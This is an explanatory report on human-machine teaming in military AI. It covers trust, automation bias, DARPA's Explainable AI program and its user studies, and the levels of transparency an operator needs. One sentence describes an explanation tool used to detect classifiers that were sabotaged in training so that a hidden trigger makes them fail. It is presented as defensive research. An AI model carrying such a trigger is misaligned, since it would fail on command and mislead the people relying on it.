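# Human-Machine Teaming in Military AI and How Much Explanation Operators Need

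## What does human-machine teaming mean in a military setting?

Human-machine teaming means designing systems so that people and machines share a task, with each adjusting to what the other does. Armed forces use the phrase for arrangements as different as a pilot landing with the help of flight software, an intelligence staff sorting drone footage with an image-recognition program, and a fighter pilot giving orders to uncrewed aircraft. The machine is often only software, not a robot, and increasingly it is software that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

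Human-machine teaming is appealing because it divides work between people and machines according to their strengths. *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a UK Ministry of Defence concept paper on how British forces might fight with AI and robots, says computers can sort large volumes of structured data without tiring, while people can exercise judgement in ambiguous situations. For example, a soldier in an urban assault may have to tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun. The ministry meant this division to apply only to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and expected its assumptions to stop holding if machines came near general human ability.

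In *What, Why and When?*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) point to the heavy losses of equipment and troops in recent wars. Those losses push armed forces toward using large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, which would overload their operators unless the machines did more of the work themselves.

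### What counts as a team

Human-machine teaming has no settled definition. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, written by an American expert committee, broadly defines a team as people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee emphasizes interdependence. An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a rifle or a map, but neither is a teammate because neither has a role of its own to coordinate with the soldier's.

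The British wording is looser still. The UK Ministry of Defence writes of the "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, and *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of teaming research by Patel, Boardman and colleagues, uses nearly the same phrase. Rickli and colleagues object that this covers almost anything. In their counterexample, an operator flies a drone whose software recognises targets, then passes a target's location to an artillery unit. The person, robot and AI work together effectively, but the drone cannot take over part of the operator's job when circumstances change, and it cannot tell what the operator intends. Rickli and colleagues argue that a true team needs two-way communication, roles that shift during the task, and a shared understanding of the situation.

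*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a British-American policy guide, uses a different test, which is whether a feedback loop changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. Artillery fails this test because a gunner knows what the gun will do and the gun generates no information that the gunner must take into account. An uncrewed aircraft that classifies targets by itself passes because its output can change what the operator does next. The two definitions therefore differ on whether nearly the same drone is part of a team or a tool.

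The strict definition describes an aspiration that current technology does not meet, as Rickli and colleagues concede. The loose definition is more useful because it covers what armed forces actually buy, provided nobody concludes from the word "team" that the machine understands the mission as a colleague would. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks people will draw that conclusion, and would rather call such systems "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the metaphor, pointing out that armed forces have long worked with animals and that membership of a team does not imply equal authority. The human stays in charge, partly because the human carries the legal and moral responsibility.

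Human-machine teaming differs from two older arrangements, remote control and automation. Under remote control, a person steers the machine over a radio link and makes the decisions. Under automation, the machine carries out a fixed job by preset rules while the person watches or does something else. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a system with more capable automation needs less remote control and suffers less when an enemy jams the link. In teaming, work also moves back and forth between the operator and the machine. The operator leaves low-risk tasks to the machine and takes direct control when something ambiguous comes up, which depends on an alert arriving early enough. Under full autonomy, people do nothing after designing and launching the system, so that interdependence is gone.

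### Three teams at work

The US Navy's MAGIC CARPET, now called Precision Landing Mode, helps pilots land on aircraft carriers. Normally a pilot on approach must manage the descent path, the alignment with the deck and the angle of the wing to the airflow, and changing one disturbs the others. The software separates them. In *GHWB Tests MAGIC CARPET* (Crimmins, 2015), a test pilot explains that pushing or pulling the stick changes the descent path and moving it sideways changes the alignment, while the system holds the rest steady. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, pilots make up to 300 small corrections in the last seconds of a manual landing, but often fewer than ten with the software.

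With Precision Landing Mode, the pilot still lands the aircraft. An older Navy system had a mode in which a computer used radar data to fly the whole landing. The pilot switches Precision Landing Mode on and can abandon the approach. A landing signal officer on the ship can also wave the pilot off, and the software cannot overrule either of them.

Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* presents the carrier-landing software MAGIC CARPET as an early case of teaming, though it also cites criteria under which a tool handles inputs and a teammate pursues goals. By those criteria, the software looks more like a good tool than a teammate. The Navy has nonetheless reorganised training around its technology. Since March 2025, student pilots have been able to graduate without landing on a carrier, and they now qualify on carriers later, in the squadrons that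 prepare them for the fleet. In Air Force Times' *Carrier landings no longer required for Navy pilots’ Wings of Gold*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the change to better technology in the fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute reports a worry that pilots trained on the software may never learn to land manually, and that the Navy might eventually lose the skill.

A targeting cell is a staff that finds possible targets, checks them and passes them to someone with authority to strike. It might use a decision-support system like Project Maven, a Pentagon project whose software, according to Rickli and colleagues, detects, categorises and flags objects in surveillance footage. The software searches more video than the staff could watch. An analyst looks at each flagged object, compares it with other intelligence and rejects it or sends it on. People also supply context that the footage lacks. Ryseff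 (2024) notes in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that an AI may locate a battalion of enemy vehicles without understanding why their commander put them there.

Humans have full formal control over this system because it only makes recommendations, which anyone in the chain can refuse. But the power to refuse is less useful to someone who can't see the alternatives. The analyst sees mostly what the software has flagged, so a vehicle it passes over may never be discussed. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2018 that AI could filter information until only one choice looked rational, leaving "the illusion of a human made decision".

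In the newest of these teams, a fighter pilot directs an uncrewed jet. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight in early October 2026, the first time an F-22 had done so. The YFQ-44A is one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed ones. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave high-level directives rather than steering the jet. A November report gave a clearer picture of how much the aircraft can do with a directive. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) says that software called Hivemind had flown several of them in formation and through tactics against aircraft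 beyond visual range.

A pilot can replace one directive with another as long as the link to the drone holds. If jamming cuts the link, only the last instruction and any limits people set before take-off restrain the drone. The pilot may become overloaded before the link fails. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that mental load was already overwhelming operators. He argued that the choice of what to shoot in the heat of battle has to be largely intuitive for the person making it, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

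### In the loop, on the loop

Military writers classify human-machine arrangements by the person's role. A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs their approval before taking a given action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. The second arrangement is close to what engineers call supervisory control. The National Academies committee explains that in supervisory control, the human sets the goals, monitors whether operations look normal and intervenes when they do not.

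Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to actions more than to whole systems. An analyst who must approve every target is in the loop. A pilot directing uncrewed jets is on the loop for the flying, and would be in the loop for weapons if the pilot had to approve every shot.

Neither label guarantees control. According to the National Academies committee, a NATO working group concluded that a person has meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and can predict how the system will behave. An analyst with four seconds per target is in the loop but does not meet the time condition. The prediction condition is harder to meet, and how hard depends a good deal on how the machine acquired its behaviour.

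### Why learned systems are harder to predict

Engineers wrote the control laws behind Precision Landing Mode, so they can work out how the aircraft will respond to a given movement of the stick and teach that to pilots. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the output of an automated system predictable in this sense, meaning that anyone who knows the system's rules can work out its output. The ministry claims less for autonomous systems, whose overall activity should be predictable although individual actions may not be.

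Learning is separate from autonomy. An image classifier that only draws boxes on a screen has almost no autonomy, but its output can still surprise everyone. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a tank, and people can't read one from the finished numbers. Testers can measure how the system performs on the cases they try, but they have no written rule to predict its output for a case unlike any of those. People call such a system a black box, though the problem is more that its contents are hard to understand than that they are hidden.

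*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives a civilian example from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but did badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking alongside a bicycle. An average score can hide such a weakness. In a hypothetical case from Brookings, an operator is told that a machine teammate is 90 percent accurate. If all the failures happened in poor visibility, the system is useless in fog even though the figure is correct.

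The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that as conventionally programmed systems, which follow written rules, grow more complex, they tend to fail completely instead of degrading gradually. After such a failure, though, an engineer can look for the rule that caused it.

### One target, seen three ways

People often confuse three terms for making an AI system's workings understandable, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose a decision-support system labels a snow-covered vehicle at the edge of a wood as a rocket launcher.

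Transparency means showing the operator the system's own state and limits. Here the screen might show 70 percent confidence, an image three hours old, and a warning that the training data contained few winter scenes. This information helps the analyst decide how much weight to give the label, but it doesn't explain why the software chose it.

Explainability is a system's ability to give people reasons they can understand. For example, the system might highlight a long tube on the back of a vehicle as the feature that led to its label, and an analyst can then check whether the tube is there and whether it might be a pipe.

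Interpretability concerns how the model works internally, and it usually matters more to an engineer than to an analyst. The engineer might trace the computation and find that the label came mainly from tyre tracks in the snow, because the launchers in the training images had just been driven into position. The highlighted tube would then be a clear and plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because the model did not rely mainly on the tube.

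Usage of "transparency" and "explainability" varies. NASA researchers cited by the National Academies committee define transparency as showing what the automation is doing and why, which includes part of explainability.

A system's reasons can matter even when its answer looks right. In a hypothetical case from Brookings, a targeting system confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one, which happens to contain enemy fighters as well. The strike looks like a success, and the fault remains in the system, where it could affect later strikes.

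### Trust, reliance and two kinds of mistake

Konaev and colleagues define trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job. Reliance is what the person then does with the output. The two often occur together, but not always. An analyst may tell an interviewer that the targeting software is poor and still approve everything it flags because the queue is long. A pilot may trust the landing software completely and fly some approaches without it to keep in practice. Asking people how they feel about a machine therefore measures something different from recording whether they take its advice.

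The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the current situation, so trust should fall when fog makes the system less reliable. The UK Ministry of Defence lists understanding, predictability, familiarity and context among the things that shape trust. Familiarity is the risky one, because a long run of good results in clear weather can make operators too confident in the system in bad weather.

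Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine. For example, software might flag a truck as a missile carrier, and an analyst might send the target forward without opening a patrol report, already on the analyst's desk, that identifies the truck as a water tanker. It would also be automation bias if the software missed a real missile carrier and the analyst didn't look for one because no box appeared on the screen.

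Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even when it is good. For example, a logistics officer's route-planning software might send a convoy to a washed-out bridge, then choose safer routes than the officer does over the following year. Because of the bridge incident, the officer might still keep overruling the software and send trucks down a road it had correctly marked as dangerous.

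The analyst needed a reason to doubt one particular label, and the officer needed a fair record of the software's performance. Telling them to be careful would not have helped either of them much. A soldier driving in a partly uncrewed convoy, an example from Konaev and colleagues, needs to know what the next truck will do when it meets an obstacle.

Specialists disagree about how operators should gain this knowledge. Julie Obenauer Motley, writing for Brookings, expects that operators who cannot see why a machine acted will trust it less and hesitate. Ryseff is skeptical of explanations and thinks operators should learn how a system behaves by working with it in exercises, as they would with a colleague. Each view may suit some jobs better than others, and what someone must know about a system at a given moment to use it well has to be worked out separately for the pilot, the analyst and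 the convoy driver.

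## Why did DARPA want AI that explains itself, and what did its tests find?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, was an early backer of AI that explains itself. Between 2017 and 2021, it paid research teams to build machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs to people, and to test whether the explanations helped. The project was based on a theory about how AI had developed and what it still lacked.

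### Three waves

John Launchbury, then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, set out the theory in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He sorted AI into three waves and rated each on four abilities: perceiving the world, learning, reasoning, and abstracting, which means applying knowledge found at one level to another.

The first wave was handcrafted knowledge. Experts write what they know as rules, and a computer works out what they imply in a particular case. TurboTax, an American tax-return program, does this with the tax code. These programs reason well in a narrow field, but they do not learn and they perceive very little. DARPA ran into this problem in 2004, when it challenged teams to build a car that could drive itself across about 150 miles of desert. No car got further than eight miles. The vision software struggled to tell a shadow from a rock. Five cars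 finished a year later, and Launchbury says the big change was that their builders had started to use machine learning.

Launchbury called the second wave statistical learning and described its neural networks as "spreadsheets on steroids". Each layer of calculations stretches and squashes the data a little, until pictures of one person's face are clearly separated from pictures of another's. Training adjusts these calculations slightly, perhaps 100,000 times. The resulting network is very good at perceiving, but Launchbury thought it could hardly reason.

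The third wave, contextual adaptation, did not exist yet. A third-wave system would build a model of how something works and use it to interpret what it perceives. For handwriting, the model might describe how a hand moves when it writes a 4 or a 9. The system could then find the movement that best fits a new handwritten digit, and it might need only one or two examples to learn from. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar added natural communication between machines and people to this description and listed explainable AI among the third-wave technologies.

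Launchbury's ratings were broad judgements, not test scores:

| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Poor | None | None | Strong in a narrow field |
| Statistical learning | Strong | Strong | Nothing new | Minimal |
| Contextual adaptation (hoped for) | Strong, through a model | Strong, from few examples | Perhaps some | Strong, through a model |

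### From strange failures to reasons

Launchbury's main complaint about learned systems was that they were "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One program captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which no person looking at the picture would have written. Another recognised a panda, but labelled the picture a gibbon with 99 percent certainty after an engineer added a distortion too slight for people to see. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter and became abusive because people sent it abuse, so Microsoft took it down after 24 hours.

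These systems also could not explain their outputs. Launchbury wrote that if someone asked an image classifier why it had labelled a picture a cat, it could answer only that "cat" had the highest probability. A third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur.

DARPA's documents make the case for explanation piecemeal. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Learned systems fail in ways that people cannot foresee.
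2. A person who shares work with a machine partner has to foresee when it will fail.
3. To foresee a machine's failures, a person has to know its reasons.
4. So a machine partner has to give its reasons.

There was good evidence that learned systems fail unpredictably. The panda example is the most worrying for armed forces, because an enemy would look for such distortions on purpose. How well someone needs to predict these failures depends on their job. An operator who sends out an uncrewed vehicle must judge beforehand whether it can handle the mission, while an analyst who checks every flagged object against other intelligence can tolerate some false alarms.

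The weakest premise is that people must know a system's reasons to predict what it will do. People learn to predict dogs, aircraft and colleagues largely by spending time with them, which is Ryseff's case for exercises. Knowing why a system gave one answer may also do little to help a user predict the next. The first wave of AI should have been a warning. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that early rule-based programs could print every step of their inference, and that this still fell short of what users needed to understand them. The premise also assumes that the machine has reasons a person could follow, and one of DARPA's own teams later found that its machine had none.

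In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs (DARPA, 2018). Steven Walker, then the director, wanted to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". He argued that machines could not reason about context, so their training had to cover every eventuality, which was impossible. According to the announcement, learned systems also offered few performance guarantees and could not explain their results. Adapting to new situations and explaining results are different remedies, though. A machine that adapted well would fail less often, so its operator might need fewer explanations, but its changing behaviour might also make it harder to predict.

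### The Explainable AI program

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program began in May 2017. The agency's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page lists it among a handful of programs expected to enable third-wave systems. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a person, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave.

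That definition covers more than giving reasons. A system could warn its operator that it performs badly in fog without explaining any single output, which is closer to transparency. The definition partly avoids the weak premise because it counts a forecast of failure as an explanation, however the operator gets it.

DARPA gave the teams two challenge problems. In the first, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of video, images and text. The software raises many false alarms, and the analyst must decide which items to report and which to pursue. An explainable version might label a clip as showing two trucks being loaded and show the analyst why it did or did not recommend the clip.

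In the autonomy problem, an operator directs uncrewed systems through a series of missions. The operator reviews the systems' explanations after each mission and uses them to decide which tasks to delegate on the next one. DARPA was asking whether explanations could teach an operator when to delegate, not whether an operator could read them during combat.

Eleven teams built systems. Three worked on both autonomy and intelligence analysis, three on autonomy alone, and five on intelligence analysis alone. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. The developers could choose among three technical approaches.

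Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes it so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a part that generates explanations. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its software could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. DARPA also considered training a second network to write explanations, much as networks already wrote captions, without identifying which features the original network had used. The second network might then write a fluent explanation that had little to do with the original network's calculation.

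Interpretable models are designed so that people can follow how they work, for example as a list of rules or a diagram of causes and effects. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas used a family of models that combine logic with probability. The family includes decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. The concern was that interpretable models would be less accurate. Gunning and Aha describe an apparent trade-off in which deep learning performs best but is hardest to explain, while decision trees are easiest to explain but perform worst. They call their graph of this trade-off notional, so it shows what DARPA expected, not measured results.

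Model induction explains a finished system without looking inside it. Researchers vary the inputs, observe the outputs, and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. This works on almost any system, but the explanation describes the simpler model rather than the system itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that LIME, a widely used tool of this kind, blurs the difference between correlation and causation. Explanation tools can even highlight variables that have no statistical relationship to the outcome.

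DARPA required that explanations be tested on people. Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score could replace these tests, because an explanation's value depends on how much it helps the user. The evaluation plan compared users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none, and also included a comparison with the best existing system that could not give explanations. The teams were to measure whether users were satisfied, understood the system, did their task better, and knew when to rely on it.

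### Results across the program

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* by Matt Turek, who helped lead the program. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900. The total covers many experiments on different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a single trial of that size would be.

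Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. This alone is weak evidence that explanations help, since people can like an explanation without performing better. Two other lessons from Turek matter more to an operator. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need the help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. But the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. A military operator handling an unusual case under pressure would want help but have little attention to spare for interpreting it.

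One study with radiologists came close to DARPA's aim. Researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built software that judged whether a chest image showed a collapsed lung, and explained its verdict with similar images chosen to teach the user how it decided. The radiologists could predict the software's verdict better than they could predict the condition, so they had learned something about the software that was separate from their knowledge of lungs. To catch its mistakes, they would also have to know when its verdict was wrong.

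Several of Turek's clearest successes helped the people who build and test AI. A Berkeley technique relied on explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and raised its accuracy on aircraft types from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. A Carnegie Mellon team's explanation tool was used to find classifiers that someone had sabotaged in training so that a hidden trigger would make them fail. A person using the tool identified them better than the automated detectors of 2020 did alone.

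### An agent with nothing to explain

The team at Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, wanted to explain the behaviour of an agent that had learned to play the Atari game Amidar through reinforcement learning (trial and error with points as the reward). Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recount in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the agent looked clever because it would head towards an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment. The team hoped to generate explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going".

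The explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead of their software. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. Each time the score fell sharply, even though some of the changes made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies. The team compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, but doesn't know what the character would do in a scene the script doesn't cover.

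This suggests that a system can be competent without having reasons for what it does. A tool that gave smoother explanations might have reported that the agent was avoiding enemies, and an operator would probably have believed it. The failed attempt was still useful because it exposed a weakness that did not show in the agent's ordinary scores.

This kind of brittleness varies with training. The researchers also trained agents on 10,000 versions of another game, CoinRun. Agents trained with one learning method handled 90 percent of new versions, and those trained with the method used for Amidar handled 80 percent. These agents were small by present standards, and the finding is best read as a warning to check for memorisation before trying to explain an agent's behaviour.

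### Describing a machine and predicting it

At Oregon State University, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether explanations improve a person's mental model. Their agent controlled a tank in a simple game and had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. For every possible attack it estimated the future score, and chose the highest. The estimate was a sum:

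Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is a possible attack, and *Q* is the agent's expected score from then on. Each of the six parts covers one kind of reward or penalty, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

The researchers split 124 people with no training in AI into four groups. One group saw only the game and its score. Another also saw bars showing the six parts of the estimate. A third saw heat maps of the features that most affected each estimate, and the fourth saw both bars and maps. To make the heat maps, the researchers had altered objects, such as by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much the output changed. Everyone predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent before seeing it, and at the end described how the agent worked.

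People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars helped people notice a subtle flaw. During training the agent had sometimes fired at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still included penalties for such accidents after the random firing had stopped. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Heat maps were more useful for noticing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

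Participants did much worse at prediction. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. On some decisions, every group did worse than random guessing. On three of them, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything on the screen, and one complained that it was "confusing all around". Their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

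The bars showed the numbers the agent used to choose, so inaccurate explanations can't be blamed for this. People understood the agent better in general but still could not tell what it would do next. The experiment was short, and 14 decisions may be too few to learn from, but it bears directly on DARPA's weak premise, because knowing the machine's reasons did not reliably help people predict what it would do.

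Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, suggest one cause. People may struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent picture of its world. So the group built an agent that used a learned model of how the game would unfold to plan ahead in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In a study of 22 students, half saw the agent's look-ahead as a branching tree of possible moves and half saw explanations without the tree. The students with the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the others. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and counting comments measures how people engaged with the explanation more than whether they were right.

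### After-action review for AI

The Oregon State group also noticed that participants had to both understand the agent and invent a method for doing so. The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s as a method for learning from human decisions, and the group adapted it for AI.

A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and the assessor then works out what did happen and why, and writes down the lessons. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions. In the group's experiments, people also had to predict the agent's move before they saw it, which kept them from passively accepting its choices.

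In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the method on 65 people who knew strategy games but not AI. Two groups saw the same explanations, but only one followed the review procedure. Everyone watched the planning agent lose a game and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points, which together contained ten flaws. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type next round, although the opponent owned a single building that could make only one. The flaws came from the agent's real errors, though the researchers exaggerated those too small to notice easily.

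| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the flaws found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real flaws | 18% | 12% |

The review group did better on each of the ten flaws, a substantial improvement that came from changing the procedure and not the AI. It still missed more than three-quarters of the flaws, and about four in five of its reports were false alarms, even after a tutorial of at least half an hour and with 10 to 40 minutes for each decision. Dodge and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the group's recall, the share of flaws it found, as high.

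The experiment doesn't show which part of the review procedure helped. People in the review group answered more questions and had to finish one line of the explanation before starting another, so some of the benefit may have come from having to be thorough. This hardly matters for an armed force, which could adopt the whole procedure in training. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using explanations is a kind of learning, and that giving someone an explanation is not enough.

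The final study at Charles River supports the same conclusion. Druce and colleagues asked StarCraft II players to defend a base with two groups of marines and let them hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had rigged the helper to fail in about a third of the rounds. One hidden rule made it fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

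Without explanations, players formed ideas about the helper that the researchers call "impressively wrong". Some decided the helper was useless after a few failures. Others thought it was scared of big enemies, or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was attacking whatever was nearest. A few understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. After the team's explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. Many lured enemies out of the bottom-left corner so that the helper would work.

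Here explanations did help people predict what the AI would do, and they acted on those predictions, but the conditions were favourable. Each flaw was a short rule that someone had planted, which is far easier to state and remember than most weaknesses of a learned system. The players also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud before exploring on their own. Druce and colleagues add that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI might make a better teammate than a powerful one that people can't predict. If so, designers can sometimes make an AI predictable without having it explain itself.

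### Has the third wave arrived?

Launchbury expected machines to reason once engineers gave them explicit models of how the world works. Large language models instead learned to reason by training on enormous amounts of text. They are built as second-wave systems, yet they hold conversations, take on unfamiliar tasks and write out their reasoning in ordinary words, so Launchbury's rating of "minimal" for reasoning is out of date. Much of what Prabhakar hoped for from the third wave, including natural communication and reasoning about new tasks, now exists.

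The three-wave account did not cover the possibility that a statistical system could learn to produce reasons as just another output. The closest idea in the XAI program was a second network that writes explanations. With that network, as with the new models, the written reasons may not be what produced the answer.

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) introduced a new DARPA research program to possible bidders in February 2026. Grosof, the program's manager, describes machine learning as broadly useful and fluent in dialogue, but weak on both assurance and explainability. The slides cite two 2025 papers that cast doubt on whether language models really reason, *The Illusion of Thinking* and *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Models have improved so much since then that these papers are poor evidence about what current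 systems can do. Grosof's concern about assurance still applies, because a model can reason well without giving its user a way to verify a particular answer.

CLARA aims to fix this by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules and can prove each one. On its *CLARA* page, DARPA criticises the industry's habit of tacking reasoning components onto a language model, and says it wants the logic built in. In one of Grosof's examples, a targeting system has a built-in rule against striking too close to a school bus, and people can inspect its logic line by line. This is recognisably Launchbury's third wave, which was also meant to combine handcrafted knowledge with statistical learning because he thought each would fall short alone. AI now largely has the abilities that DARPA expected from the third wave, but DARPA is still funding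 research into the kind of machine it thought would have them.

DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was already controlling a modified F-16 fighter in flight tests, with a human on the loop to supervise it.

While the earlier XAI program judged an explanation by what it did for a person, CLARA sets targets for the proof itself, which must be logical, arranged in levels, and limited in how far it expands when someone opens up a step. One bidder asked whether such proofs would be enough to establish "strong explainability to humans", or whether teams should plan for the ethics reviews required for experiments on people. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need such reviews.

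That may be reasonable for early theoretical work, and the evaluators could still run their own experiments. But most CLARA teams can now design explanations without watching anyone use them. Even with accurate explanations, the Oregon State participants usually could not find the agent's flaws.

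## What must a machine show a human teammate?

DARPA's theory started from a machine's reasons, but researchers who study teamwork usually start from coordination, which requires a machine to show less. Two pilots can fly in formation without knowing why the other prefers a certain turn, as long as each can see where the other is and roughly predict what the other will do next.

### Seeing, predicting and redirecting

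Suppose an operator sends an uncrewed aircraft to photograph a bridge, and on the way it leaves its route and turns north. To keep working with it, the operator must be able to notice the turn, predict what the aircraft will do next, and redirect it. Engineers call these requirements observability, predictability and directability.

Being able to observe, predict or redirect a machine is not much use without the other two. An operator who sees an autonomous aircraft turn but cannot redirect it can only watch, while one who can redirect it but cannot predict what it will do will either interfere constantly or step in too late. Predictability saves the most effort, because an operator who correctly expects the aircraft to skirt a radar and rejoin its route does not need to watch it do so.

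How much a person needs to steer a machine and predict its actions depends on how they give it orders. Western armed forces favour mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this could work with machines and concludes that several principles of mission command apply to them only in some contexts. An operator who gives an aircraft a purpose instead of a route has less steering to do but more to predict, because the aircraft can carry out the order in more ways.

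A machine must also get information from its teammates, since they may have facts it needs. In one test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro and three teammates had to tell a pilot where to land. A ground liaison recommended a zone called Bravo, which had fire and medical cover and a newly resurfaced runway. Kimi mentioned a weather report that ruled out a different zone, then agreed on Bravo. Nobody asked the liaison what Bravo's crew had said, and the team sent the jet to Bravo, where the runway was flooded. Kimi failed all six runs. It chose another zone when it had all the facts itself, so it failed because it did not ask its teammates for them.

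Members of a good team also have matching expectations about who will do what and what will happen next, which psychologists call a shared mental model. The human's expectations are fairly easy to test. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes a surveillance game whose players answered questions about an AI aircraft, such as whether it would go for a distant cluster of targets or a single one nearby, and whether it would detour on the way to an area it had been ordered to search. Someone who can answer these correctly has a useful mental model, even without knowing how the software works.

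Understanding a machine teammate better does not guarantee that the team will perform better. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured learning between people and a robot improved the people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's results.

### Three levels of transparency

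Jessie Chen and colleagues introduced the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014 as a way to decide what a machine should display. It borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided awareness of a changing situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen. The model has a level of display for each of these three parts.

Level 1 covers the machine's current state and goals. The operator's screen shows that the aircraft is heading north, off its planned route, with 60 percent of its fuel. It also shows that the goal is still the bridge, so the operator can tell that the aircraft is taking a detour and has not abandoned the mission.

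Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the detour. The aircraft has picked up a radar signal ahead that resembles one from an air-defence battery, and the northern route stays out of the battery's range. An operator who knows that friendly forces destroyed that battery yesterday can tell from this that the detour may be based on a mistake.

Level 3 adds projected outcomes and uncertainty. The aircraft will reach the bridge nine minutes late, with fuel for one pass instead of two, and the software estimates a 70 percent chance that the signal comes from an air-defence battery. If ground troops need the photographs within five minutes, the detour defeats the purpose of the flight even if the battery is real.

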